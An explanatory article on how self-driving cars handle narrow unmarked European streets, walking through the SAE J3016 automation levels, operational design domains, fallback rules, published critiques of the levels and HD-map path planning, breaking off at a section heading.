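# Self-driving cars on European streets without lane markings, and what the levels of driving automation guarantee

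## What is a street without lane markings, and what are the levels of driving automation?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to drive itself for part or all of a trip. Systems differ in how much of the driving they do, on which roads they can do it, and who has to act when something fails. Since 2014, engineers have sorted them into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Many streets in European towns are difficult for these systems because the streets have no painted lanes, two cars often cannot pass each other, and people walk and cycle where cars drive.

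A street without lane markings might be a lane in the old centre of a German town, just under five metres wide from wall to wall, with traffic in both directions and no centre line. Residents park along one side, which leaves less than three metres, enough for one car. A kerbed strip of pavement runs past the first few houses and then ends, so people walk in the road from there on. An alley joins from the right between two house corners, and about 20 metres further on the lane bends out of sight.

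### What replaces the paint

On a road with painted lanes, the lines on either side show the driver where the car should be. The centre line shows which part of the road is for oncoming traffic and, if it is solid, that nobody may cross it. A line across the lane shows where to wait. In the old-town lane, the driver has to work all of this out from the edges of the road, general rules and what other people are doing.

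Germany's national road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013, with amendments up to January 2026), requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, even when nothing is coming the other way. It defines a lane as the part of the roadway that a vehicle such as a car needs to travel unhindered, so a lane doesn't need painted markings. By this definition, the example street has room for one lane, which traffic in both directions has to use.

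A driver who has to pull out to the left around a parked car, an obstacle or a narrowing must let oncoming traffic through. In the example, the driver on the side with the parked cars waits. If cars were parked on both sides, each driver would have to pull out and let the other through, so the rule alone would not settle who goes first.

Priority to the right applies at the alley, so a car coming out of it goes first, however small the alley looks, unless signs set a different order or the side road is a farm or forest track. The driver who has to wait must show early on that they will do so, especially by slowing down. If house corners block the view, that driver may edge slowly into the junction until they can see.

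Drivers must normally be able to stop within the distance they can see. On a roadway so narrow that they might endanger oncoming vehicles, they must be able to stop within half that distance, which leaves the other half for the oncoming vehicle. A car at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *t* is the reaction time and *a* the deceleration under braking. One second and 7 metres per second squared are plausible values for an alert driver on dry ground. The driver in the example can see 20 metres ahead and so must be able to stop within 10, which with these values means driving no faster than about 24 km/h. If all 20 metres were available for stopping, the maximum would be about 40 km/h.

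Drivers settle the rest by custom, flashing their headlights, waving or reversing a few metres. The German traffic code allows for this. It requires everyone in traffic to be constantly cautious and considerate, and drivers who have priority to give it up when the situation demands it. But another driver may rely on them to give way only after the two have reached an understanding.

### The kinds of street

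An unmarked street has no painted lines dividing it into lanes. Such streets are common in Germany, and the law requires them in large parts of its towns. The general speed limit in built-up areas is 50 km/h, but authorities can set up 30 km/h zones, especially in residential districts and where many people walk, cycle and cross the road. The code of the Bundesministerium der Justiz prohibits lane lines, traffic lights at junctions and compulsory cycle paths in these zones, and requires priority to the right as the basic rule at junctions. The zones do not include main through roads.

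According to ADAC, the German motoring club, about 85 percent of Munich's urban street network lies in 30 km/h zones. This figure indicates how much of the network lacks lane lines, but not how many streets are as narrow as the old-town lane, since many in these zones have kerbs, proper pavements and room for two cars. The same ban on lane lines applies to bicycle zones, a newer type, though authorities must mark the road surface with a bicycle symbol at regular intervals. In central shopping areas with many pedestrians, authorities can set zone limits below 30 km/h.

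A shared street is one where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles use the same surface. Several countries give such streets a separate legal status. The best-known model is the Dutch *woonerf*, roughly "residential yard", where pedestrians may use the full width of the street and cars move slowly among them. The German equivalent is the *verkehrsberuhigter Bereich*, or traffic-calmed area. Stadt Rheine, a town administration in north-western Germany, summarises the rules for these areas. Vehicles must move at walking pace, which the town gives as 7 km/h. Pedestrians may use the whole width of the street, and children may play anywhere. Drivers must not endanger or obstruct pedestrians and must wait if necessary, while pedestrians must not hold up vehicles needlessly. Drivers may park only in marked spaces, so these streets can have painted markings but no lanes. Drivers leaving the area for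 another street must make sure they endanger nobody and cannot simply rely on priority to the right.

Switzerland has the *Begegnungszone*, or encounter zone, where the speed limit is 20 km/h and pedestrians have priority. These zones exist in shopping streets as well as residential ones.

The *Ministerielle Leitlinien*, the Luxembourg government's street design guidance on apaisement.lu, describes a pedestrian zone as a single-level surface that people on foot can use across its whole width. Only residents and delivery drivers may drive there, and they must take the shortest route.

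The look of a street does not determine its legal status. *Gemeinsame Nutzung des Strassenraumes*, a German paper, points out that people in Germany may walk and cross wherever they like only where a sign makes the street a traffic-calmed area or a pedestrian zone. The old-town lane has no such sign, so it is legally an ordinary street, even though people and cars share the space beyond the last piece of kerb. A driver there meets the same people as in a *woonerf* but has to follow different rules. A self-driving car also has to tell the two kinds of street apart, though the cobbles will look much the same to its cameras.

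### How a self-driving car works

The car carries cameras, usually radar, and often lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. The software uses their readings to identify the road surface, other vehicles, people and fixed objects. It also works out where the car is, in many designs by comparing the readings with a detailed map made in advance. It then predicts where everyone nearby is likely to be over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that fit those predictions, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second because a prediction is out of date as soon as someone changes direction. Painted lines help at nearly every step. They help the car locate itself, narrow down where other drivers will go, and mark out most of the path in advance. Without them, the software has to work out a path from other evidence.

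### The driving task, its conditions and its failures

The six levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the standard in January 2014. It prepared the April 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number.

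The 2021 first edition of ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* is still current, though the British standards body BSI lists it as under review. BSI's German counterpart, DIN, lists a draft successor and says work on it began in August 2023.

Everything in the standard builds on the *dynamic driving task*, which is all that someone has to do from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six subtasks:

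1. steering;
2. speeding up and slowing down;
3. watching the surroundings, recognising objects and events, and preparing to respond;
4. carrying out the response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle noticeable, with lights, horn, indicators or gestures.

The driving task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel. In the old-town lane, a driver can do all six subtasks in a few seconds: edge to the right, slow down for the alley, notice a man with a pushchair, stop for him, choose the gap behind the last parked car to meet an oncoming van in, and wave the van through. The third and fourth subtasks are together called *object and event detection and response*, a term that matters for the levels. It means watching and responding.

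The definition of steering includes detecting where the vehicle is relative to the lane boundaries. On a street without lane markings, a wall, a kerb or a row of parked cars has to serve as the boundary.

The second term is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which a manufacturer designs a driving feature. Section 6 of the standard lists lane markings as one of the variables, along with roadside barriers, median strips, road types, weather, light and geography. Each feature has a single ODD that combines all its variables, and the feature works as designed only when every one of them is satisfactory. So a dry, sunlit street with slow traffic is still outside the ODD of a feature that needs lane lines if the street has none.

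SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded for a short stretch, the feature can continue by combining its sensors, using a digital map or following the vehicle in front until the lines reappear. When the lines later fade for a longer stretch, it prompts the human to take over. On the old-town lane, such a feature would be in the second situation from the start, because there are no lines further along.

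*Fallback* is what the human or the system does when a failure prevents the system from doing its part reliably, or when the car leaves the ODD. A human can keep driving, or the human or the system can bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the place, the car may stop in its current path, leave the flow of traffic first, or, in some designs, return to its depot. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and Level 3 exists because a system can have one without the other.

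### The six levels

To place a feature, SAE International looks at five things in order. Put as questions, they are:

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the speed control?
2. Does it perform both at the same time?
3. Does it also do the watching and responding?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an ODD limit it?

A feature is at Level 0 if the answer to the first question is no. It is at Level 1 if only the first answer is yes, Level 2 if the second is also yes, and Level 3 if the third is yes as well. A system that also performs the fallback is at Level 4 if its ODD is limited and at Level 5 if its ODD is unlimited.

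| Level and SAE name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who handles the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Human and system, one part each | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human | Limited |
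| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

To put a car above Level 0, a system has to do its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with nothing else is at Level 0. A car with only old-fashioned cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed without reacting to anything outside the car.

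A level of driving automation applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car might have adaptive cruise control, which maintains the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The manufacturer assigns each feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do.

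At Levels 1 and 2, the human is driving all the time, even with hands off the wheel. SAE International calls these features "driver support", though "driver assistance" is the more common name. The human has to supervise them constantly because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. A system at Level 3 or above is called an *automated driving system* and performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is engaged.

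When a Level 3 system is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user". This user doesn't have to watch the road but must be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm go off without having monitored it. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over. The user must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

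At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond to anything, and the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm. A Level 3 system may sometimes pull over by itself if there is a hard shoulder, but it may not manage to if it fails on a bridge without one. It stays at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition every time. Wendling also said "There are no in-betweens!" in rejecting labels such as "Level 2-Plus".

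A Level 5 system is not limited to an ODD. It must be able to drive anywhere on the road network in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled human driver can reasonably manage in an ordinary car. Its designers may not exclude night-time, rain or particular districts. SAE International defines "on-road" as publicly accessible roadways, including car parks, that serve cyclists and pedestrians as well as vehicles, so the old-town lane qualifies.

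### The old-town lane at Levels 2 to 5

A Level 2 feature in the lane would have to steer and control the speed. The driver would still have to notice the man with the pushchair, give way at the alley and judge whether the oncoming van will wait, even if the feature happens to handle some of this well. The driver also has to be ready to take over at once, with or without a warning. If the feature steers by lane lines, it may switch off at the first house, or the driver may not be able to switch it on at all. It might also stay on in a street it wasn't designed for, because SAE International expects only Level 3 and 4 features to monitor the limits of their ODD and prevent operation outside them. The driver has to decide whether using a Level 2 feature there makes sense.

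A Level 3 feature can drive on a street like this one only if the manufacturer has included such streets in its operational design domain (ODD). Otherwise, the feature must prompt the human to take over in good time before the car turns in. While the feature is driving, it has to do everything the driver did before, and the human may look away. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that it makes no sense to hand over the driving when safety depends on an immediate reaction, so the system also has to deal with emergencies, such as a child running out from between the parked cars.

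During a handover, a car travelling at 20 km/h covers about 28 metres in five seconds, but in the example the view ends after 20 metres. After a request to intervene, the system would therefore usually have to slow right down or stop while the human looks up and makes sense of the scene. If the human never responds, the car may come to a controlled stop where it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy, not fallback, which remains the human's job at Level 3.

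If a sensor fails halfway along the lane, a Level 4 feature must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without relying on a human to take over, and the lane has no hard shoulder to pull onto. Stopping on the spot can qualify, but it would block both directions, and the Bundesministerium der Justiz lists narrow places and places with poor visibility among those where drivers may not stop. If the failure allows it, driving slowly to a wider spot would be better. During fallback, the standard allows the system to continue with reduced speed or steering range, and even to leave its ODD temporarily.

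A Level 4 car may also get remote help, within limits. Wendling's example was a double-parked vehicle that a driverless car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line; in the old-town lane, it could be a delivery van with its hazard lights on. The car is at Level 4 if a person in a control centre sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, which is called remote assistance. If the person steers the car with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car is at Level 3, though the passengers might not notice the difference.

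A Level 4 service does not have to enter the lane. Its operator could leave the old centre out of the ODD, carry passengers throughout the rest of the town with nobody at the wheel, and still meet the definition of Level 4.

A Level 5 system does not have that option. Local drivers of ordinary skill get through the lane every day, in the dark and in the rain, so the system must be able to drive it too, along with every other street in its region that such drivers can manage. It may give up only in conditions that would also stop them, such as glare ice or a flood, and it must then bring the car to a safe stop and wait for conditions to improve.

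## What does a level guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A level defines what the people in a car have to do while a feature is engaged. According to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, they drive and monitor at Level 2, stay available to take over at Level 3, and just ride at Levels 4 and 5.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the terms, distinguishes between having to drive partway through a trip to keep it safe and having to drive just to reach the destination. A Level 3 user may have to drive for safety, but a Level 4 user never does. A Level 4 user will still have to drive the rest of the way if the feature works only on motorways. If the user falls asleep and misses the prompt to take over, a Level 3 car may be in danger, while a Level 4 car will stop by itself short of the destination.

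SAE International limits this promise in section 8 of J3016, explaining that a Level 4 system can perform the fallback only if the system itself still works. The car may also have a simpler function that stops it wherever it is if the backup power fails after the main supply, or if the driving computer breaks down. That function is optional, and SAE places it outside the levels.

### The manufacturer declares the level

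A level records what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, so nobody measures it. In section 8.2, SAE International states that no complete set of tests could identify or verify a feature's level. A test shows what a car did on certain streets on certain days, whereas the level specifies who has to act in every situation the feature might meet, including untested ones. Two cars could drive through the old-town lane a thousand times in exactly the same way, yet one would be at Level 2 if its manual required the driver to keep watching, and the other would be at Level 4 if its manual allowed the driver to sleep.

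Outsiders can still dispute a level if they know how the system works. SAE gives the example of a feature sold as Level 4 that occasionally relies on a remote human to perform the fallback. That feature is Level 3 because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4.

Poor performance, however, does not by itself change the level. If a manufacturer designs a car for every road and it stops at the old-town lane because it cannot drive there, it is still a Level 5 car, but it has a defect. A resident watching could not distinguish it from a Level 4 car that stops there as designed because its manufacturer knowingly left such lanes out of the operational design domain (ODD).

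By the same reasoning, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. A prototype that its developers intend for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle during road tests, even though a safety operator supervises it the whole time. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a car as Level 2.

Section 8.1 adds that J3016 is not a specification and imposes no requirements. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum distance between breakdowns, so falling short of Level 4 doesn't make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

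### The numbers are not a ranking

The levels run from 0 to 5, but a higher level is not necessarily better. Under Section 8.3, the numbers are names for categories and don't rank them by merit, technical sophistication or when they reach the market. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have driven themselves for decades and count as Level 4. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology.

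The standard also has no levels in between. Labels such as "2.5", "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" don't conform to it, and neither does calling a Level 3 feature "partial Level 4" because it can bring itself to a safe stop in most conditions. Each level specifies who or what is responsible for watching the road and for the fallback, and nobody can be half responsible for noticing a child between parked cars. A driver using a "Level 2++" feature has the same duty as a driver using a Level 2 feature, though the plus signs may suggest otherwise.

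### A Level 4 car blocks the alley

Suppose the lidar fails on a driverless Level 4 taxi while it is passing the parked cars in the old-town lane, where less than three metres of width remain. The other sensors don't provide enough information for the car to continue, so it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop.

A self-driving taxi can stop within its current travel path and still meet the definition of Level 4, as long as nobody on board has to do anything. SAE International accepts such a stop as a minimal risk condition.

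The car also blocks the street to motor traffic. At 1.8 metres wide, it leaves about a metre beside it, so pedestrians and most cyclists can squeeze past. The delivery van behind it has to reverse out, and an ambulance has to find another way in, which may not exist.

None of this disqualifies the car from Level 4, because the definition concerns the risk of a crash and doesn't limit how long or how often the car may block a lane. A service whose taxis do this every week is at the same level as one whose taxis do it once in ten years. Fetching the car falls under what the standard calls fleet operations. SAE says these may include responding to breakdowns, but that doesn't oblige anyone to come within a given time.

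A fault is only one way for the taxi to end up there:

- It may stop in front of something it cannot identify and wait for remote assistance. SAE's example is an empty bag that looks too big to drive over. The trip simply continues once a person has looked at the pictures.
- A passenger may pull an emergency stop lever, if the car has one. Section 8.9 allows the car to stop in its path in response.
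- The whole driving system may lose power, in which case the stop is outside the levels, as described above.

The driver of the van behind has the same problem each time.

A Level 3 car might clear the lane sooner than a Level 4 car, because it normally has a qualified person in the driver's seat who can reverse it out by hand if the steering and brakes still work. The manufacturer of a Level 4 car could exclude such lanes from the car's operational design domain, or fit enough backup equipment for the car to drive slowly to a wider spot, but a town can't tell from the label "Level 4" whether the manufacturer has done either.

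### What if the Level 3 user does not respond?

*A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) examines the 2016 edition of J3016. Under that edition, a Level 3 system that reaches its limits prompts the human to take over and switches itself off after an appropriate time. This leaves nobody driving if the human is still looking at a phone when the system switches off.

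They compared several designs by their expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the human takes over in time. *B* is the benefit if the human does, *S* the benefit if the system deals with the situation itself, for example by stopping safely, and *C* the cost if nobody is in control. A system that switches itself off at the deadline has the expected utility

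*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

A system that keeps control until the human has actually started driving, and otherwise tries to reach a safe stop, has

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

The second is better by (1 − *p*)(*S* + *C*), which is positive whatever the exact values, as long as some people sometimes fail to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a request that the human can refuse. With this design, the car deals with the situation after a refusal but still switches off if it gets no answer, so it is better than the first design and worse than the second.

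They concluded that Level 3 as SAE had defined it was not a reasonable target for engineers, and that a level was missing between 3 and 4. SAE could either bring back a level from the 2014 edition of its standard, where the system alerts the human but can stop the car safely by itself, or rewrite Level 3 to describe such a system.

The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for both designs, because both give the human the same information and the same time. This is doubtful, because people who know that the car will stop by itself have less reason to hurry. More trips would then end with a car stopped in the road, which would reduce the advantage of the second design. There would still be little reason to prefer a moving car with nobody in control.

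In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International now explains that a Level 4 car may prompt its passenger to resume driving, provided that the car reaches a minimal risk condition if the passenger ignores the prompt. The design that Inagaki and Sheridan preferred therefore fits within Level 4 and does not need a new level.

At Level 3, however, an automatic stop is optional. Under the 2021 edition, the system still disengages "an appropriate time" after the request, so a manufacturer could build the system Inagaki and Sheridan warned against and correctly call it Level 3. SAE has fixed the classification, but whoever designs or approves the car must still solve the safety problem.

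### Levels without places

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), social researchers who interviewed people developing the technology, object to the numbered scale itself in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They argue that six ascending numbers encourage the belief that automation grows in a straight line, replaces human work as it grows and is better the more of it there is. They also argue that the scale leaves out where a system operates. For example, the vans that the robotaxi company Waymo ran on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport are both Level 4 but have little in common.

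One proposal is that descriptions of self-driving vehicles should start from the conditions in which the vehicles work, including the road layout, infrastructure, traffic rules and how other people on the street behave.

One of SAE's two replies is that the levels are not a ranking (section 8.3). Stayton and Stilgoe knew this passage from the 2018 edition and answered that people read numbered categories as a ranking anyway. They are surely right, and a disclaimer on page 36 of a technical document will not change how people read the levels.

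The other reply is stronger. According to section 6 of J3016, an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both the level and the ODD. SAE International calls the combination a usage specification, and "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres" is close to one of its examples. So the standard does provide a way to describe the surroundings, but it has no fixed list of what an ODD description must contain, and companies can advertise the level without the ODD. For the old-town lane, a town council would learn more from "streets at least four metres wide, with or without lane markings" than from any of the six level numbers.

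Stayton and Stilgoe argue that a test car that needs a backup driver can be no higher than Level 3 in practice, whatever its developers hope to build, while SAE classifies it by the intended product. Even Level 3 seems too high for such a car, since a Level 3 user may look away from the road and a safety operator is not allowed to. SAE's rule makes sense for engineers, who need a stable name for what they are developing. But the level is nearly useless to people who live on a test route, because their safety depends on how well the operator is paying attention.

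*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), SAE's own ten-year review, is more favourable to the standard. It describes how J3016 changed as its users learned. At first the standard gave engineers a common vocabulary. Later editions covered the human roles more fully, and then the organisations around the car, such as fleet operators and remote assistance centres. The review also acknowledges a struggle to accommodate "hybrid visions" of driving automation. It is a fair defence of J3016 as a working tool for specialists, but it does little to answer Stayton and Stilgoe, whose complaint is about what happens when non-specialists encounter the level numbers.

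### Koopman on misuse

Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the levels for years. In Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he called them "hopeless for general public education". He had seen journalists, regulators and even technologists misunderstand them, and had failed to write an accessible summary himself.

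In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman also suspects that some of the confusion is deliberate, because manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between Level 2 and Level 4. Drivers who believe their car is more capable than it is will pay less attention. The way SAE assigns levels allows a second kind of misuse, in which a company declares a system that is almost a robotaxi to be Level 2 and keeps a human in the driver's seat. The human is then responsible for everything the system misses, and the company may avoid the stricter rules for automated driving systems.

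*Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2024) proposes a remedy that contradicts section 8.3. Koopman would make "Level 2+" an official term for a Level 2 feature that can also turn at junctions or take motorway exits, and have lawmakers regulate it together with Level 3. A feature that only follows one road, even if it changes lanes, would stay at Level 2.

His reason is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always gets things right. The supervising driver has to judge both the traffic and how the car will respond to it. If there is an obstacle ahead, the driver has to decide how long to wait to see whether the car will brake.

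In the old-town lane, supervising is harder than driving, even though the driver has less to do, because there is hardly any time to wait. An alert driver there can go about 24 km/h and still stop within the required 10 metres. If the car is steering when a van comes round the bend, and the driver takes one extra second to find out whether the system has detected it, the car can go no faster than about 16 km/h and still stop in that distance.

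SAE replies to most of this in section 8.1 of J3016, where it states that the document classifies features and doesn't judge their safety. Koopman accepts that description. In a November 2022 post, he argued that no government should put the SAE levels into its safety regulations, partly because J3016 doesn't require a Level 2 feature to refuse to work on roads it wasn't designed for. He addressed the 2024 proposal mainly to lawmakers for the same reason. He and SAE hardly disagree here. A classification that imposes no requirements can't serve as a safety rule, and those who use it as one are mistaken.

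### Other ways to sort the cars

Koopman has his own scheme, which he calls vehicle automation modes. Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, presents it as an addition to the SAE levels and not a replacement, since engineers can go on using the numbers. autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels* lists the four modes:

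| Mode | What it means for the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The person drives, and the car helps |
| Supervised automation | The car steers and controls its speed, and the person watches and steps in |
| Autonomous operation | The person has no duty to watch the road |
| Vehicle testing | A trained operator supervises a system still in development |

The modes have no numbers, so nobody will mistake them for steps in a progression. Testing has its own category, which settles the argument about prototypes in a way that residents can understand. However, the simplified names hide SAE's distinction between a human who must respond to a request to take over and a passenger who can sleep.

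Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to car manufacturers, also uses everyday words, describing its products by whether the driver's hands are on or off the wheel, whether the driver's eyes are on or off the road, and whether there is a driver at all. The distinction between eyes on and eyes off matches the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, but the one about hands has no equivalent in J3016, where a Level 2 driver may or may not be holding the wheel. That makes the scheme useful to buyers, but it could also mislead them, because "hands off" sounds like permission to relax, and a person using a hands-off, eyes-on system is still the driver.

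Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, wrote a set of categories for consumers and surveyed how accurately people interpreted them compared with the six SAE levels. The consumer categories had mixed benefits. They did not test Koopman's modes or Mobileye's terms, which might do better, but the result suggests that some of the confusion comes from the subject and would remain under different labels.

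These schemes all describe what the person in the car has to do, so none of them would have helped anyone foresee that the taxi in the alley would inconvenience people outside it.

### A bet on Level 5

In March 2022, the programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood 10,000 dollars that "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" would be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030 (Atwood, 2022, *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*). The loser will pay the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

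Atwood defined "major cities" as any of the ten most populous cities in the United States. "Completely autonomous" means that the vehicle performs all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. The passenger of such a vehicle gets in and chooses a destination, and the journey requires no human attention or interaction.

Suppose that in 2029 a robotaxi company serves every street in Los Angeles, day and night, with nobody in the driver's seat, but its cars never leave the city. Under J3016, Carmack would normally lose his bet, because a system that can only drive in one city has a limited ODD and is at Level 4. Most passengers would probably say he had won, but in section 8.7 SAE International specifically warns against calling such city services "fully automated". For someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 car could replace all the trips that other people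 make in an ordinary car.

The company could reply that its cars can drive anywhere and that it keeps them in Los Angeles for business reasons. Under a similar exception in Section 8.8, a car that can handle all roads in the United States may still be at Level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico. SAE doesn't explain whether the exception could apply to a car kept within a single city. Atwood would also find it hard to prove the company wrong, because the manufacturer assigns the level, no set of tests can verify it, and failing on a road would not automatically lower it.

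Atwood's wording is stricter than the standard in other places. A Level 5 car may stop driving on glare ice, because a typically skilled driver would too. But an icy side street is neither a natural disaster nor much of an emergency, so the bet might require the car to keep going. SAE also allows a remote human to advise a driverless car without any change in the car's level. If "zero human attention" covers that person as well as the passenger, a single request to the control centre for advice would break the condition.

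No reading of the bet requires a car to drive the old-town lane. A Level 5 system only has to cover its own region of the world, so a car built for the United States could qualify without being able to drive in Germany.

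## How does a car find its path where no lanes are painted?

Lane keeping normally relies on painted lines. A camera detects the line on each side of the lane, the software calculates the car's distance from each, and the steering keeps the car between them. According to CARIAD's *How do self-driving cars navigate with limited road lane markings?* (2023), an article from Volkswagen's software company, this works reliably on motorways, where the lines are clear and the layout is standardised. Volkswagen's Travel Assist can work with a single line, so it also works on some country roads without a centre line, but the old-town lane has no lines at all.

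*OpenLane-V2*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, explains why missing lines are a problem for the software at junctions, where the paint usually stops for a few metres. A car follows the middle of its lane, which the software calculates from the lines on either side. Without lines, the calculation has no input and the planned path is empty. An unmarked street presents the same problem along its whole length.

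Where no lanes are painted, developers can mark the car's path on a detailed map in advance, have a neural network draw the street layout as the car drives, or train a network to output the path directly.

### A path drawn in advance

In August 2013, a Mercedes S-Class drove itself the 103 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim in stages, with a safety operator at the wheel. The route went through 23 villages, some with narrow streets. *Making Bertha Drive*, by Ziegler, Dang and colleagues, describes how the car used cameras, radar and a high-definition map, which shows road edges, paths and rules in far more detail than a navigation map. Researchers still build maps of German cities from the same kind of elements.

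To make the map, the team drove the route with a pair of cameras and calculated the positions of points around the car from the two images. They combined these points into a picture of the road from above and drew the map on top of it. The map is made up of *lanelets*, stretches of lane with one way in and one way out. Two chains of points describe each lanelet's left and right edges. The team drew about 2,000 lanelets for the route by hand, so the edges can follow a kerb or a house wall where there is no paint. The map also stores speed limits, priority rules and which traffic lights apply to which lane.

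For each trip, the software joins the lanelets on the way to the destination into a corridor. It then looks for the path through the corridor with the lowest total penalty. One of the penalties keeps the car in the middle:

*w* · |½(*d*_left + *d*_right)|²

*d*_left and *d*_right are the distances to the two edges, positive for a point to the left of an edge and negative for a point to its right. Between the edges they have opposite signs, so they cancel out in the middle. The weight *w* sets how much this penalty counts relative to the other penalties, which discourage the wrong speed, hard acceleration, jerks and sharp turning.

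A drawn path only helps if the car knows where it is on the map. Satellite positioning can be off by metres between tall houses, and Ziegler and colleagues needed an accuracy of about 20 centimetres. Their car photographed the street with a rear-facing camera and searched each picture for distinctive points that also appeared in the pictures used to make the map. The map stored the three-dimensional position of these points, so the software could calculate the camera's position from where they appeared in the new picture. In towns, the result was often accurate to within centimetres. Open country has fewer distinctive points, so a second method ran in parallel and compared painted lines, kerbs and tram rails with the map. The missing paint in the old-town lane therefore matters little for this step, because the house fronts provide plenty of points to match.

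Cars with lidar do the same with shapes, shifting and turning the latest laser scan until it fits a stored cloud of points. The car moves during the scan, which distorts it. If the laser turns ten times a second, a car at 20 km/h travels 56 centimetres during each turn. *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization* (2023) describes a way to correct this. In one test of the method, the average squared distance between scan and map after alignment was 2.1 square centimetres, compared with 3.0 or more for two standard methods. This measures how well the shapes fit, not how far off the car's position is.

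Suppose the gap beside the parked cars in the old-town lane is 2.8 metres wide and the car is 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors out. If the car drives exactly in the middle, it has 35 centimetres on each side. A position error of 20 centimetres would use up more than half of that margin, before counting any error in the map or the steering. An error of two or three centimetres would hardly matter.

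### When the street differs from the map

The map does not show parked cars. If a street is 4.8 metres wide from wall to wall and cars parked along one side take up 2 metres, the middle of the street is 2.4 metres from the opposite wall, but the middle of the remaining gap is only 1.4 metres from it. A car that kept to the middle of the street as drawn on the map would hit the first parked car.

The Mercedes avoided this by measuring obstacles with its front cameras and treating them as limits that no path could cross, whatever the penalties. The software decided whether to pass each obstacle on the left or the right. It also checked whether obstacles with gaps too small for the car formed a chain from one edge of the corridor to the other. If so, it set a stop line in front of the chain. In the old-town lane, a rubbish bin that sticks out 0.8 metres from the free wall would complete such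 a chain.

On its first drive, the car stopped twice and could not continue without its operator. Roadworks blocked the lane the first time, and a double-parked delivery van blocked it the second. The car could have passed the van, but the team had prohibited it from going more than a metre into the opposite lane. Both times, the car detected the blockage and stopped safely, but it was not allowed to leave the drawn path and had no other path to take.

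After a lasting change, such as a new kerb, the map stays wrong until somebody corrects it, and mapping takes a lot of work. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes, a collection of sensor recordings from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen with very complete maps. Drawing and checking 60 square kilometres of map took more than 10,000 hours, or about 170 hours per square kilometre.

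With drivers' consent, CARIAD collects data from customers' cars on road features and the paths they drove. The company combines this data into a map that other cars can follow where they see no markings. This depends on enough equipped cars using the street, which is more likely on a country road than on a small street with a dozen residents. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 study on a campus, compares the stored map with one that a network generates on the spot, and uses the differences to update the stored map.

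### A map drawn while driving

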